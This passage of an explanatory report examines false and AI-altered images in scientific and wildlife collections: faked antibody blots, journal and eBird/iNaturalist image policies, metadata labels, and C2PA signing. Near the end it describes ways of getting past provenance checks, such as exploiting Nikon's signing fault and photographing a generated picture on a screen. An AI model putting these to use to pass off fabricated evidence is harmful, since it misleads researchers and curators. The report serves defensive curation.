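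False images of plants also spread on social media. Aloi's *Fighting a new invasive species* describes Facebook and Instagram posts of ten-foot hostas and bright teal geraniums, some with mock-Latin names. Many comments express wonder or ask where to buy the plant, though Aloi acknowledges that some probably come from bots. Online shops had already been selling seeds for impossible flowers for more than a decade, often with thousands of recorded sales, so people were fooled by false plants long before models could generate pictures of them. The invented names may do more harm to a reference collection than the colours do, because a gardener can tell that a teal geranium is false, but somebody who gathers pictures automatically by searching for Latin names may never look at them.

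There is little evidence of false images in printed textbooks and field guides. Among the known cases, the set of AI-drawn bird stickers comes closest to a field guide. Good evidence is also lacking for stock-photo libraries, Wikimedia Commons and image search results. All of these sources may still contain false images. A publisher can replace a bad picture in the next printing without telling anyone, and a teacher can delete a slide without leaving a public trace. Journal cases are easier to find partly because journals have to announce them.

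Teachers worried about attractive errors long before AI. The Chinese news portal Sina's November 2026 report on the bird stickers opens with a story by the writer Lu Xun about his anatomy teacher, Mr Fujino. Lu Xun had slightly moved one of the blood vessels in his drawing of the forearm. Fujino agreed that the drawing looked better that way, but he corrected it and told Lu Xun that an anatomical diagram was not art and that nobody could change how the real thing was. The doctors who straightened their ruler also wanted a tidier picture, and theirs was printed uncorrected.

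### Faked blots in antibody catalogues

Reference images on antibody sellers' product pages can also mislead people. An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular target, usually another protein, and biologists buy antibodies to find that target in their samples. In a western blot, the antibody should produce a dark band at a height that corresponds to the target's size. Sellers post pictures of such blots as validation, meaning evidence that the antibody works.

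On 17 May 2026 the image investigator Sholto David found a fabricated validation picture in the catalogue of Thermo Fisher, probably the world's largest laboratory supplier. By August a group of volunteers had collected 18,943 suspect images for 17,495 products. Richardson (2026) describes their findings in *At least 15 companies are selling antibodies using faked validation data*. In many pictures somebody had apparently painted over unwanted marks. In thousands of others, blots for different proteins had the same background, down to the specks, with the bands moved to where each protein's band should be. G-Biosciences alone had 6,388 such pictures, all made from two backgrounds.

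There is no good evidence that image generators made any of these images. Richardson attributes the painting to Photoshop or a similar program, and the repeated backgrounds suggest copying. A diffusion model starts each picture from new noise, so it would be unlikely to reproduce the same specks thousands of times. Richardson did not test every image for AI and has no explanation for the numerals in the backgrounds of a few images from one company. But ordinary editing can explain nearly everything the group found.

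Richardson does suspect that AI wrote some of the text around the pictures. Thermo Fisher's product pages show what look like quotations from papers that used each antibody. Sander Kersten complained that one of these was invented. According to it, Kersten's team used a Thermo Fisher antibody in a paper from 2000, but the team had ordered its antibody from another company. Richardson found that none of the supposed quotations on the site came from the papers cited, and believes that an AI model wrote them as summaries. Thermo Fisher labels another summary on the same pages as AI-generated, but not these.

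Suppose a biologist buys one of these antibodies because the catalogue shows a single clean band, but her own blot shows three bands or none. She will probably suspect her sample or technique first, since the seller's image seems to prove that the antibody works, and she may lose weeks repeating the experiment. It would be worse if the antibody bound to another protein of about the right size, because her band would then match the catalogue and she would publish a measurement of the wrong protein. A false validation image can affect every experiment that relies on the product.

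False images spread further when sellers copy them. Several companies often sell the same antibody under their own names, and they seem to reuse the manufacturer's pictures. One blot for an antibody against the protein HAS1 appeared in the catalogues of four sellers. A buyer who compared the catalogues could have mistaken the repeated picture for agreement between four companies. Anyone who collects images from several websites can also mistake copies for independent evidence.

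The cost of testing partly explains this. Richardson cites an estimate by Ayoubi and colleagues (2024) that most antibodies bring in less than $5,000 in total sales, while a thorough test, which compares normal cells with cells that lack the target protein, costs about $25,000. A picture costs almost nothing to produce, while a seller with a large catalogue would lose money by testing every antibody.

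Thermo Fisher denied manipulating or fabricating data, and later reported that its review had found no effect on how the antibodies perform. It also warned customers that its blots may have been "edited, optimized or otherwise adjusted for presentation". ProteoGenix removed the pictures from all 362 affected products but went on selling them, and at least one still had a "Validated" tag. Bioss accepted responsibility for everything under its name and promised to pause any claim it could not confirm. LSBio told Nature that the entries were less than 0.04% of what it offers. Richardson could not tell where that figure came from. The company's website lists 312,144 antibodies and the group had flagged 2,536 of them, which is about 0.8%, or twenty times LSBio's figure.

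Even that number is probably too low, because Richardson did not audit any catalogue completely and left out many suspicious pictures whose resolution was too poor to judge. The numbers also can't be used to rank the companies, because problems are harder to detect when a seller posts small, blurry pictures.

### The cases nobody catches

Nearly all these pictures had mistakes that gave them away to a careful reader. The rat figure had nonsense labels, and the gout figure had the wrong bones. In the NEJM photograph, the numbers on the tape were out of order. Mu told Retraction Watch that the doctors left them alone to keep the data authentic, although "it would have been very easy to fix those disordered numbers with AI". Somebody with worse intentions would have fixed them, removing the PubPeer commenter's biggest clue.

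Faked blots have usually been caught because people reuse them. The Journal of Cellular Biochemistry recently retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats after investigators found its images in other groups' papers, 23 of them according to Retraction Watch's *'Electrophoresis porn'* (2026). A forger who generates a new blot for each paper leaves no duplicates to find. Gu, Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that software could produce realistic laboratory images, so this method has been available for years.

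Bik, quoted by 裴, concluded from the rat figure that if images this bad can pass peer review so easily, more realistic ones have probably already entered the literature. Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, agrees that the known retractions are "likely just the tip of the iceberg" and is most concerned about believable pictures with small scientific errors.

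A reviewer who overlooks gibberish on a diagram is unlikely to spot a well-made false micrograph. This shows only that such an image could get through review, and the number in print also depends on how many people submit one. That number can't be estimated from the known cases without knowing what share of convincing fakes investigators catch. Suppose they have found nine crude fakes and one convincing one. If they catch only 1% of the convincing kind, there are about 100 of those in the literature, but if they catch half, there are about two.

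Convincing generated fakes might also be rarer than Li and Bik fear. The antibody catalogues contained thousands of pictures made by copying and painting, which went unexposed until outside volunteers found them. Forgers whose copied and painted images escaped detection had little need for a generator. This may change as investigators get better at finding duplicates, because a newly generated blot would then be safer for the forger.

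Recent cases can also go uncounted because exposing them takes time. Readers caught the rat in three days and the ruler in 11, but convincing image generators have been widely available only since about 2022, so any case known so far was caught fairly quickly. The erectile dysfunction study took seven years to expose. If a synthetic blot published in 2024 takes as long, it will not be exposed until 2031.

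## Setting the rules for what a collection accepts

Many of the people behind these false pictures, such as the oriole's photographer and the doctors who moved the ruler, did not mean to deceive anyone. A written acceptance rule can prevent mistakes like these if contributors can read, before submitting a picture, what they may do to it, but the rule will do much less to stop a forger.

### Banning tools or judging the result

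A collection can forbid certain software, or it can require accurate pictures regardless of the software used. A ban on AI is short, and most people know whether they asked a chatbot to improve a photo. But a user in *AI edited vs AI generated images* points out that many routine edits, such as removing dust or adjusting contrast, now use AI. A literal ban would exclude these harmless edits and still admit eBird's Bald Eagle photo, which was distorted with an ordinary shadow slider.

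eBird starts from accuracy. A picture must faithfully represent the organism and its surroundings as they appeared at the time, and this applies to traditional software as much as to AI. The difficulty is that a curator usually has only the picture and can't compare it with the scene. Nobody could tell from the edited Grasshopper Sparrow alone that the bird had been holding food. eBird therefore adds a list of forbidden techniques, including AI "enhance" features and chatbots. Photographers can check their own steps against the list even if they can't tell whether the result is right.

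Whether a picture counts as accurate also depends on its purpose. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Frankel describes digitally deleting the petri dish from a photograph of a yeast colony. Frankel considers this acceptable because the edit didn't change the colony's shape, which was the data in the picture, and because such changes are always noted in the accompanying text. The same edit would break the rules of eBird and iNaturalist, which both forbid replacing a background.

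Both positions are reasonable. Frankel knew what the yeast picture was evidence of, but the keeper of a wildlife archive can't know whether later researchers will need a detail that a photographer removed, such as the food in a robin's bill. iNaturalist users have had a similar argument about pictures of insects cut out and placed on a plain white background. One user would accept them because the software adds nothing that wasn't in the original file. Another objects that cutting out the insect removes clues to its size and the plant it was sitting on.

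### How the two wildlife policies compare

eBird, whose policy also covers the Macaulay Library, describes iNaturalist's policy as similar to its own. The two agree on most edits.

| Edit or type of picture | eBird and Macaulay Library | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to exposure, colour and contrast | Yes, if the result looks natural | Yes, if the result is accurate |
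| AI noise reduction | Only at very low levels that invent no detail | Yes, with no separate limit |
| AI upscaling | No | No |
| Generative fill, or removing a branch | No | No |
| Field sketch | Yes, if the observer made it at the time | Yes, in limited numbers, if the observer drew it while watching the organism |
| Automatic phone processing | No specific rule | Usually, unless it has clearly made the picture inaccurate |

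The most important difference is over noise reduction, which removes the grainy speckle in photographs taken in poor light. iNaturalist simply lists AI-assisted noise reduction as acceptable. eBird shows why this is risky with a photo of a Black-chested Mountain Tanager, in which AI sharpening and noise reduction added false detail to the feathers, beak and branch. Such a photo could still fail iNaturalist's general test of accuracy, but a photographer who read the list would have no reason to expect that.

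eBird's rule is safer but harder to follow. Its quick guide accepts "moderate" noise reduction, its longer list allows the AI kind only at very low levels, and its closing advice is to avoid such tools altogether. Few photographers can judge whether a slider at 15% has invented part of a feather. It would be clearer to tell people to leave AI noise reduction off and upload the grainy picture, since both sites accept imperfect photographs.

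Phone processing is more awkward because the photographer may be unable to turn it off. iNaturalist asks users not to vote against such pictures unless the processing has clearly made them inaccurate. This is fair to the photographer, but it could let in the striped lizards that one specialist blames on Samsung phones. The specialist usually gives such records a broader name, which works for a map of lizards but less well for training. The specialist wonders whether voting against the picture would better protect the data that iNaturalist's recognition software learns from.

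Both sites accept a rough pencil sketch but refuse a polished generated picture of the same bird. A sketch made in the field contains only what the observer noticed, and nobody will mistake it for a photograph. A generator adds details that the observer may not have seen. iNaturalist refuses sketches made from memory for a similar reason.

### What happens to a picture that breaks the rules

At the Macaulay Library, curators and reviewers decide what the collection accepts. Other users can report a suspicious picture through a form, and eBird plans to let them flag pictures directly. A curator who finds a problem can apply one of two tags, and the staff usually contact the contributor to explain.

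The "Over-edited" tag is for a real photograph that has been edited too heavily. The picture stays public and searchable, with the tag as a warning that it is less reliable, and the contributor can replace it with a less edited version. The "Artificial" tag is for a picture that is wholly or substantially generated, or so altered that it no longer reliably shows the organism. This tag removes the picture from checklists, search results and species pages, so only the contributor and Cornell Lab staff can see it. Both tags also change how eBird uses a picture in its scientific output, although the policy doesn't specify how. Contributors who think a tag is wrong can ask for a review.

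iNaturalist relies on its users instead. If someone has altered a real photograph, iNaturalist asks others to vote "No" on whether the evidence accurately depicts the organism or scene. If the community agrees, the observation becomes casual grade, which keeps it out of the Research Grade data that go to GBIF, but the picture stays visible. One user's flag on a wholly or mostly generated picture has a stronger effect, because iNaturalist then hides the picture as well as making every linked observation casual.

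The flag is faster than the vote, but a mistaken flag hides a genuine photograph from most users until the owner objects and somebody corrects it. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, the person who set up the flag says it is for anything that "basically didn't start out as real photo of an organism," but an identifier often can't tell how a picture started. When there is real doubt, the vote is the better first step because it leaves the picture where others can examine it.

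The two systems can treat the same picture differently. The altered Grasshopper Sparrow began as a real photograph, so iNaturalist users would be expected to vote against it, but it would remain visible. The Macaulay Library would tag it as Artificial and hide it from the public. Macaulay's treatment is safer for anyone collecting training images, because a downloaded image can easily become separated from the vote against it.

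Macaulay's approach also preserves more evidence in the case of the Puerto Rican Woodpecker, whose photographer submitted a real photo together with a generated image. eBird tags the generated image and keeps the real photo as good documentation. On iNaturalist, flagging the generated image would make the whole observation casual, even though the real photo is sound. The observer could presumably restore the record by removing the generated image.

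eBird and iNaturalist are both lenient about first mistakes. eBird takes no further action over a single bad picture that the contributor corrects, but it may hide all of a person's checklists and media after repeated Artificial tags. It treats a rare-bird record supported by a convincing generated image as falsified. iNaturalist usually warns people before suspending them, unless they are clearly malicious or post such pictures on a large scale.

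### Where processing becomes fabrication

Macaulay's two tags are Over-edited and Artificial. eBird would use Over-edited for a low-resolution photo of a Large Ground-Finch that somebody put through an AI upscaler, which smoothed the real feathers until they looked painted. It would use Artificial for the Grasshopper Sparrow with the missing food and the extra stripe.

Both pictures began as photographs and both contain invented detail, so they differ in how far they would mislead someone, not in where their pixels came from. The upscaled finch still looks like the right species, though its plumage is useless for study. The sparrow's anatomy and markings are wrong. If the upscaler had reshaped the finch's bill, which is the main way to tell ground-finches apart, that picture would belong in the Artificial category too.

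This distinction is sensible, but applying it requires a curator who knows the species well. Many sparrows have a dark stripe beside the throat, and eBird admits that curators could find the altered picture very hard to detect.

Rules are difficult to set in microscopy because altering the picture can be part of the experiment. Bright light can damage living cells, so biologists sometimes take dim, noisy images and use software to estimate what a clearer image would have looked like. The software learns to do this from pairs of noisy and clear images. If those images all show healthy cells, in which certain fibres are nearly always unbroken, the software may fill in real gaps in the fibres of a diseased cell, and the biologist would miss them.

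Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* allows AI-assisted imaging as part of a research method if the authors name the tool and version and describe its use well enough for others to repeat it. It doesn't allow authors to improve a microscope picture with AI while preparing a figure, so whether a program is acceptable could depend on the stage at which they use it.

That makes sense for a journal, whose readers can examine the method, but a full description of the software doesn't show that the fibres are real. An image collection should therefore mark the restored picture as processed and keep it with the original recording, so that later users can check whether the fibres were visible before the software ran. The makers of the disqualified Nikon contest video could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing the two versions side by side.

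### What journals allow

Journals print many pictures that explain an idea and aren't evidence, so their rules have to separate these from pictures that are. Elsevier's rules, which *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) introduced to authors in August, do this most clearly. They let authors use AI for flow charts, timelines and diagrams of an experiment's steps, but the caption must name the tool and explain how the authors used it. AI may help to draw a graph only if the result comes directly from the data by a method that others can repeat.

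Elsevier is much stricter about what it calls primary research images, which include micrographs, western blots, scans and photographs of patients. Authors may not use AI to create or alter them, and must use established image software even to change the brightness.

The main sentence of this ban, in *Generative AI policies for journals*, forbids AI images representing data "that were not directly obtained in the research." Read literally, this would let authors alter pictures of data they did obtain. Elsevier clearly doesn't mean this, because its examples list altered micrographs and blots as inappropriate. A curator who borrows a publisher's rule should therefore borrow the examples too.

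Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, judges AI by the risk of each use rather than the type of tool. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses into green, amber and red, and puts "creating photorealistic images (deepfakes)" in the red group along with fabricating data. The company's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says "Generally no" to generated images in publications. This restriction covers scientific diagrams and cartoons as well as photographs, but not flow charts or simple graphs. Authors who use a non-generative AI tool to enhance a picture must say so in the caption, and editors then consider each case.

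Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science* reports that Springer Nature may make an exception for generated pictures in articles specifically about AI. Without this exception, a study of fake micrographs couldn't include examples. The publisher also allows pictures from tools built on particular scientific data that others can attribute and check. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* requires such pictures to carry the label "AI-generated".

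These bans address legal concerns as well as accuracy. Springer Nature cites copyright law, and Elsevier bans general-purpose image generators for graphical abstracts, the small pictures that summarise an article, partly because of licensing. A museum that wants to keep false specimens out of its collection doesn't necessarily need the same restrictions on its posters.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, relies on disclosure and doesn't forbid generated images. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose any use of AI, including image creators, and to describe it in both the cover letter and the paper. Failing to disclose it may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

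These approaches would have had different effects on the picture of the rat with the impossible anatomy. A disclosure rule alone wouldn't have kept it out, because the authors complied with one. Elsevier might have accepted a generated diagram of the laboratory steps in principle, in which case an editor would have had to notice that this one was wrong. Springer Nature's general ban would have excluded it without anyone checking the anatomy.

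For the photograph with the garbled ruler, Elsevier's ban on altering patient images with AI has a clear advantage over a disclosure rule, because the editor can ask for the original. If the rule required only disclosure, an editor who learned about the edit would still have to work out what else the software had changed.

### Illustrations that carry a label

A collection may have good reasons to keep generated pictures, such as teaching people to recognise them. In MIT News, Frankel argues that such a picture should never serve as documentation, but accepts it as illustration if the label states that AI made it and gives the model and prompt used. The researcher should also supply any picture that accompanied the prompt. These details help a curator see what evidence the generated picture could have been based on.

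Wikimedia Commons, the media library that supplies Wikipedia, applies a broader test. Its page *AI-generated media* allows AI pictures only if they are realistically useful for education, and users can nominate the rest for deletion. This test is hard to apply to the set of AI-drawn bird stickers. A child could probably learn to recognise a robin from a sticker, but could not learn how a hummingbird stands from one that shows it with a sparrow's legs. 凤凰网 reports that the reference photographs had open licences for only 1,986 of 11,064 species. The developer had a second AI model score the drawings. Labelling every sticker "AI illustration" would be honest but would not show which ones were wrong, so a collection should also have someone who knows the animals approve each picture.

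Labels also need a separate field that software can check, because a sentence in a picture's description is enough for a careful reader but not for a program that selects pictures automatically. In April 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Image Suggestions uses AI-generated images from Commons* recorded that a tool for adding pictures to English Wikipedia articles was offering editors AI images from Commons. When asked whether the tool could easily exclude them, a developer replied that it was "not easy". The only method the developer knew for marking AI pictures was a tag in one of the upload forms.

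### A ban on generated images in taxonomy

A false picture could be especially damaging in the formal naming of animals, because scientists may use the name for centuries. In *Synthetic Species*, Anderson proposes a ban on generated images by the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for animal names.

Taxonomists were arguing about photographs long before this. Campos, de Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the debate*, trace the dispute to 2014, when Minteer and colleagues wrote that scientists no longer needed to collect a specimen to describe a species or to prove its rediscovery. They argued that good photographs, sound recordings and DNA were enough, and that killing one of the last members of a rare species might help drive it to extinction. Krell and Wheeler replied that describing a species without a specimen, when one could be preserved,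 "borders on taxonomic malpractice". They added that a population too small to lose one animal was probably doomed anyway, and that taxonomists can use a specimen to answer questions about anatomy that they can't answer from a photograph.

The case of an owl from Oman partly supports both sides. In 2013 a group of ornithologists named it *Strix omanensis* from photographs and recordings, without a specimen. Two years later, other researchers compared museum specimens and found that the bird closely resembled the original specimens of Hume's owl, *Strix butleri*. The familiar owls that everyone had been calling Hume's owl were therefore the unnamed species. DNA later confirmed this. The photographs had correctly shown that the Omani owl differed from the familiar ones, but researchers needed the old specimens to determine which species already had a name.

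Anderson's ban would have made no difference here, because the photographs were genuine. It would not have prevented the Greek goblin shark case either. A member of the public posted a photograph of a supposed goblin shark on a beach in 2020, and scientists published it in 2022 as the first record of the species in the Mediterranean. Other experts noticed that the animal's gill slits, body proportions and lack of teeth were wrong. The original team first argued that the animal was an embryo, then retracted the record. The picture probably didn't come from a text-to-image generator, because convincing ones weren't yet available in 2020.

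A ban could still be useful. It would stop honest authors from using AI to sharpen a photograph of a real specimen or complete a damaged wing, and it would give editors a simple reason to refuse such a figure. It would be even more useful if the commission also decided what happens to a name if the picture behind it turns out to be false. But a person who invents a mantis to get a new species named will not declare how they made the picture. Requiring a specimen would stop that person, though it would carry the risk that worried Minteer. Requiring physical evidence wherever scientists can collect it safely, with a narrow exception for very rare animals, would probably protect taxonomy better than only banning generated images.

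### What strict rules cost

Strict rules mostly affect people who read and obey them. *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, an article on birdwatching, describes using Photoshop to remove two small, distracting branches and calls such edits "something of a moral grey area". It notes that photographers could already do this with older tools and a lot of patience. Many photographers would be surprised to learn that eBird forbids such edits. If they first learn of the rule when someone publicly accuses them of fakery, some may stop contributing, and the collection will lose their honest pictures too. Neither eBird nor iNaturalist has published figures on how often this happens. iNaturalist asks its users to assume good faith and explain the problem politely.

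People who ignore a ban on AI images may never be caught, so a collection can't verify a promise that it contains none. Campos and colleagues showed nine AI-generated animal pictures to 621 people from universities and the general public. Six of the nine had an average rating of about 4 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "real but highly modified". For an invented striped leopard, 82% chose the top rating, which meant a real picture with only ordinary processing. The respondents weren't expert curators, and the survey contained no real photographs for comparison, but the pictures came from 2023 generators, and newer ones may be more convincing.

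An unenforceable ban can still reduce contamination if most of the false pictures come from people who would have followed it. It is most likely to work when contributors see it on the upload form, in words that don't require them to know how their software works. A museum collecting photographs of wild plants might write:

> Please send the picture as your camera or phone saved it. You may crop it and adjust the brightness and colour. Do not use AI to sharpen, enlarge, clean up or fill in any part of it. If you have already done this, tell us and send the original as well. If you no longer have the original, we may keep the picture as a labelled illustration, but we will not count it as a record of the plant.

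The last two sentences give contributors a reason to be honest. Someone who has only the edited file can still offer it without hiding the edits, and the curator learns that a real plant may have grown at that spot and may be worth going back to photograph.

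## Checking where an image came from

A museum can ask contributors to send each picture exactly as the camera saved it, but the curator still has to check whether they did. A convincing fake has no visible flaws, so the curator needs evidence of the picture's history. This could be the settings stored in the file, a label, a cryptographic signature, the instrument's original data, or the plant itself, though better evidence is generally harder to obtain.

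### Camera metadata

EXIF data often include the camera model and coordinates as well as the time and exposure. Nearly every camera and phone records these data automatically. eBird asks contributors to edit their pictures in ways that keep the data accurate, because it may one day need them for verification.

EXIF data are useful for finding honest mistakes. If a birdwatcher enters a sighting for 12 May and the file is dated 12 April, someone can ask which date is right. Missing EXIF data are weaker grounds for suspicion, because many websites delete them from genuine photographs to protect the photographer's privacy.

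EXIF metadata is poor evidence when someone wants to deceive. *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* points out that people can easily fake it without leaving a trace in the file. It can also mislead when everyone is honest, because a program that reworks a photograph can copy the original's EXIF into the new file. An "improved" photo of an oriole could therefore have the time, place and camera model of the original.

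### Labels that declare a source

A label can tell users directly whether a camera or a generator made the picture. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news organisations, publishes a list of these labels, called the digital source type, with 17 current terms (IPTC, 2024). An untouched photograph is a "digital capture". The picture of the Scottish willow tit would be "created using Generative AI" if a model made all of it. The Brazilian oriole picture would be "edited using Generative AI", and the eagle picture with the extreme shadow setting would be "human-edited media".

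The terms work less well for AI noise reduction. IPTC classes sharpening and noise reduction as "algorithmically-altered media" if they leave the main content unchanged. For a news editor, eBird's over-sharpened tanager photo meets that condition because it still shows a tanager on a branch. But the software invented some of the feather detail, which is the main content for someone studying moult. A wildlife archive therefore shouldn't treat the label as a sign that a picture is safe to use.

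IPTC has a term for pictures that a phone merges from several frames, but it covers only "non-generative AI". If a phone adds stripes to a photo of a lizard, the phone's owner has no way of knowing whether the term applies.

IPTC recommends that generators write the label into a picture's XMP data, a block of text stored in the file, or into a signed C2PA record. An XMP label is free and easy for software to read, but anyone can change or delete it, and it helps only if websites display it. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer has posted code that would let the software behind Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons read and show the IPTC field. The developer wasn't sure what to call the field, because users might take "Source of digital media" to mean the person who supplied the file.

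DICOM, the standard format for medical images, gained an optional "Synthetic Data" field in March 2024. According to DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024), the value is YES if some or all of the content "was made artificially rather than being a faithful representation of acquired data". Anything derived from such a file, such as a cropped copy, should also be marked YES. Because the field is optional, a blank doesn't show whether an image is synthetic.

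The other fields in a synthetic scan may look normal. DICOM allows the file to name the scanner model that the software imitated and to give an X-ray tube voltage, although no X-rays were involved. This helps people test hospital software, but if the synthetic label is lost, a curator who checks the remaining fields will find a plausible scanner and plausible settings. The proposal acknowledges that people who slip false scans into medical records will ignore the label.

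It is also unclear how hospitals should mark a real scan that AI has cleaned up. DICOM has a separate code for "processing equipment", which includes software that applies an AI model. A hospital could reasonably use that code and leave the synthetic field blank, even if the software had added a small patch of tissue that doesn't exist.

Biodiversity collections are less well served. Many describe their images with Audiovisual Core (formerly Audubon Core), which borrows its fields for species names and places from Darwin Core, the main standard for species records. TDWG maintains both standards. Its *Audiovisual Core List of Terms* (2026) has no field for AI or for the digital source type, but it does have fields for the capture device, the technique used to create the file, the item an image was derived from, and any associated specimen.

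A museum could put an AI label in the free-text comments or in the "subtype" field, which has its own list of values. If none of those values fits, the museum may use a term from elsewhere, but TDWG lets other software ignore it. The simplest solution would be for TDWG to add the IPTC field to Audiovisual Core, which already borrows IPTC's fields for cities and countries. GBIF could then let users filter out generated pictures.

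### How C2PA signs a picture

C2PA lets a reader detect changes to a picture or its label. The C2PA technical specification, *Content Credentials*, explains the process using a camera as an example.

When someone takes a photograph, the camera first calculates a hash of the image data, which is a short string of characters that depends on every part of the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. SHA-256, a common method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so two different pictures will practically never share one.

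The camera then writes statements called assertions, which can include the camera model, the time, a thumbnail and the hash of the picture. It lists the assertions in a short document called a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera stores inside the picture file.

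A forger could create a pair of keys and claim they belong to Leica. To prevent this, a recognised authority issues a certificate that links a public key to its real owner. C2PA keeps a Trust List of authorities whose certificates readers can accept.

If the photographer edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own. The new manifest contains a list of the changes, a hash of the edited picture and the program's signature.

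To check the result, a reader's software recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest. It then checks the signature, confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on the Trust List and hasn't been revoked, and displays the history.

The reader can't check the earlier steps as thoroughly, because the file normally contains only the final picture. Nobody can recalculate the original hash without the camera's pixels. The editing program should have checked that hash when the photographer opened the file, and C2PA has the program record the result, so the reader relies on that program. A curator who wants to see exactly what changed still needs the file from the camera.

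### From a signing camera to iNaturalist

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs a willow tit with a Fujifilm X-T50, which can sign its pictures. The camera adds the first manifest. The birdwatcher crops the photo in Adobe Lightroom, which adds a second manifest recording the crop. Anyone who receives the file can see that it came from an X-T50 and that Lightroom recorded only a crop.

The history is less clear if the birdwatcher crops the photo in a program that doesn't support C2PA. That program may delete the manifest, or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches, which makes a harmless crop look like tampering. If the birdwatcher later opens the file in Lightroom and exports it, Lightroom can sign the new version. According to C2PA, the new signer "implicitly attests to the crop action". This may be good enough for a newspaper whose picture editor has looked at the photo, but it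 is much less reassuring for an archive, because Lightroom would sign the file in the same way if the unrecorded edit had added a stripe to the bird's throat.

The birdwatcher then uploads the picture to iNaturalist, which removes the signed history if the site's users are right. Their forum posts are unofficial, but in *Is EXIF data automatically stripped from uploaded photos* one user links to a stored photo that others can download to see that its EXIF data is gone. A curator can test any archive by uploading a signed picture, downloading it again and opening it in a free C2PA checker.

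The birdwatcher still has the signed original and can send it to anyone who doubts the record.

There are good reasons to remove metadata from public copies. The coordinates in a photo of a rare orchid, for example, could lead a thief to the plant. iNaturalist hides the coordinates on a photo's page when the observer chooses to obscure the location, but a file with its metadata intact would still reveal them. C2PA has a way to redact such details, but IPTC (2026) warns that many tools don't yet support it well, and advises news publishers to remove the old manifests and sign the picture again, including only what they are willing to vouch for.

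A scientific archive could keep the original file privately, check its signature during upload and show the result on the public page. LinkedIn already does something similar by displaying an icon that users can click to see who signed a picture, although the copy it shows has no manifest. An archive would also need to include the result in its downloadable data, because someone assembling a training set won't open each image's page to check.

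The most useful check would probably be for signatures from AI generators. TikTok reads C2PA data during upload and automatically labels pictures signed by a generator. If the oriole photographer's AI tool signed its output, iNaturalist could have warned the photographer before publishing the record. The check would help honest contributors without requiring a special camera. It would miss screenshots, which have no manifest, and unsigned output from models run at home. A hidden watermark can sometimes help software recover a lost manifest.

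### Which devices and programs sign

*These are the best C2PA cameras that add Content Credentials* (Oakley, 2026) and IPTC list the main products. Canon began offering its system in May (Canon, 2026).

| Maker | What it signs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | Photos from the M11-P, M11-D, Q3 Monochrom, SL3-S and SL3-P | Oakley describes a dedicated signing chip |
| Fujifilm | Photos from the X-T50, GFX100S II and some other models | Free |
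| Sony | Photos from the α1, α1 II and α9 III, and video from some cameras | Basic signing comes with the α9 III; newsrooms pay for an upgrade |
| Canon | Photos from the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Paid, aimed at news organisations, and initially only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Nikon | Photos from the Z6 III | Suspended in September 2025 |
| Google | Photos from Pixel phones and pictures from its AI generators | |
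| Samsung | Photos edited with AI on the Galaxy S25 | |
| OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft | Pictures from their AI generators | |

Samsung's position matters here because the suspect photos of striped lizards came from its phones. If automatic processing added the stripes, the phone may not treat them as an AI edit, and the photo may have no signed warning.

An archive that accepted only signed photographs would lose most of its contributors and every picture taken before signing cameras existed. C2PA, which makes the signing standard, advises against this. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust a picture without credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a picture by missing credentials alone. IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually be a warning sign. That might work for news agencies that buy the same cameras for all their staff, but it would be unfair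 to a volunteer with an old phone, who may be the only person photographing beetles in a remote valley.

IPTC's list, which was written for news organisations, contains no microscopes, gel scanners or other laboratory instruments. An instrument maker could adopt C2PA without paying a licence fee. In the meantime, a laboratory could calculate a hash of each file on the day of recording and deposit it with its university library. If a dispute arose years later, the laboratory could show that the file hadn't changed. The hash wouldn't show how the file was made, but if a scientist swapped in a better-looking picture after seeing the results, the new file wouldn't match the hash.

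### Valid signatures on false pictures

In late August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack used a fault in the system to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. RedShark News reported around the time of Canon's launch in May 2026 that Nikon had still not restored the service.

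PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. With the default settings, the pug image still passed, although revoking the certificates should have made every affected signature fail. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic. Any collection that relies on signatures should test its software with a revoked certificate before trusting the results.

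The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told its early users that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin, so an archive that had kept no other evidence would have had no reason left to trust them. Other makers' cameras may have weak points too. Oakley lists workarounds that "seem easy" among the drawbacks of the Leica M11-P, even though its signing chip makes the data harder to tamper with.

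A valid signature proves which device or program signed an image file and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't usually identify the photographer. A person or organisation that wants to add a verified name needs a separate certificate, which costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year. Even a signature from a perfectly secure camera can't show that the scene was real. If somebody had photographed the Charlton brimstone, a butterfly with painted spots, with a signing camera, the signature would have been valid.

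The easiest trick is to photograph a generated picture on a screen or in print. Sony includes depth data in its signed records to make this harder, because a screen is flatter than a real landscape. Depth data should help with a photograph of a bird in a bush, but probably less with one of a pressed plant on a herbarium sheet, which is almost as flat as a print.

### Asking for raw files

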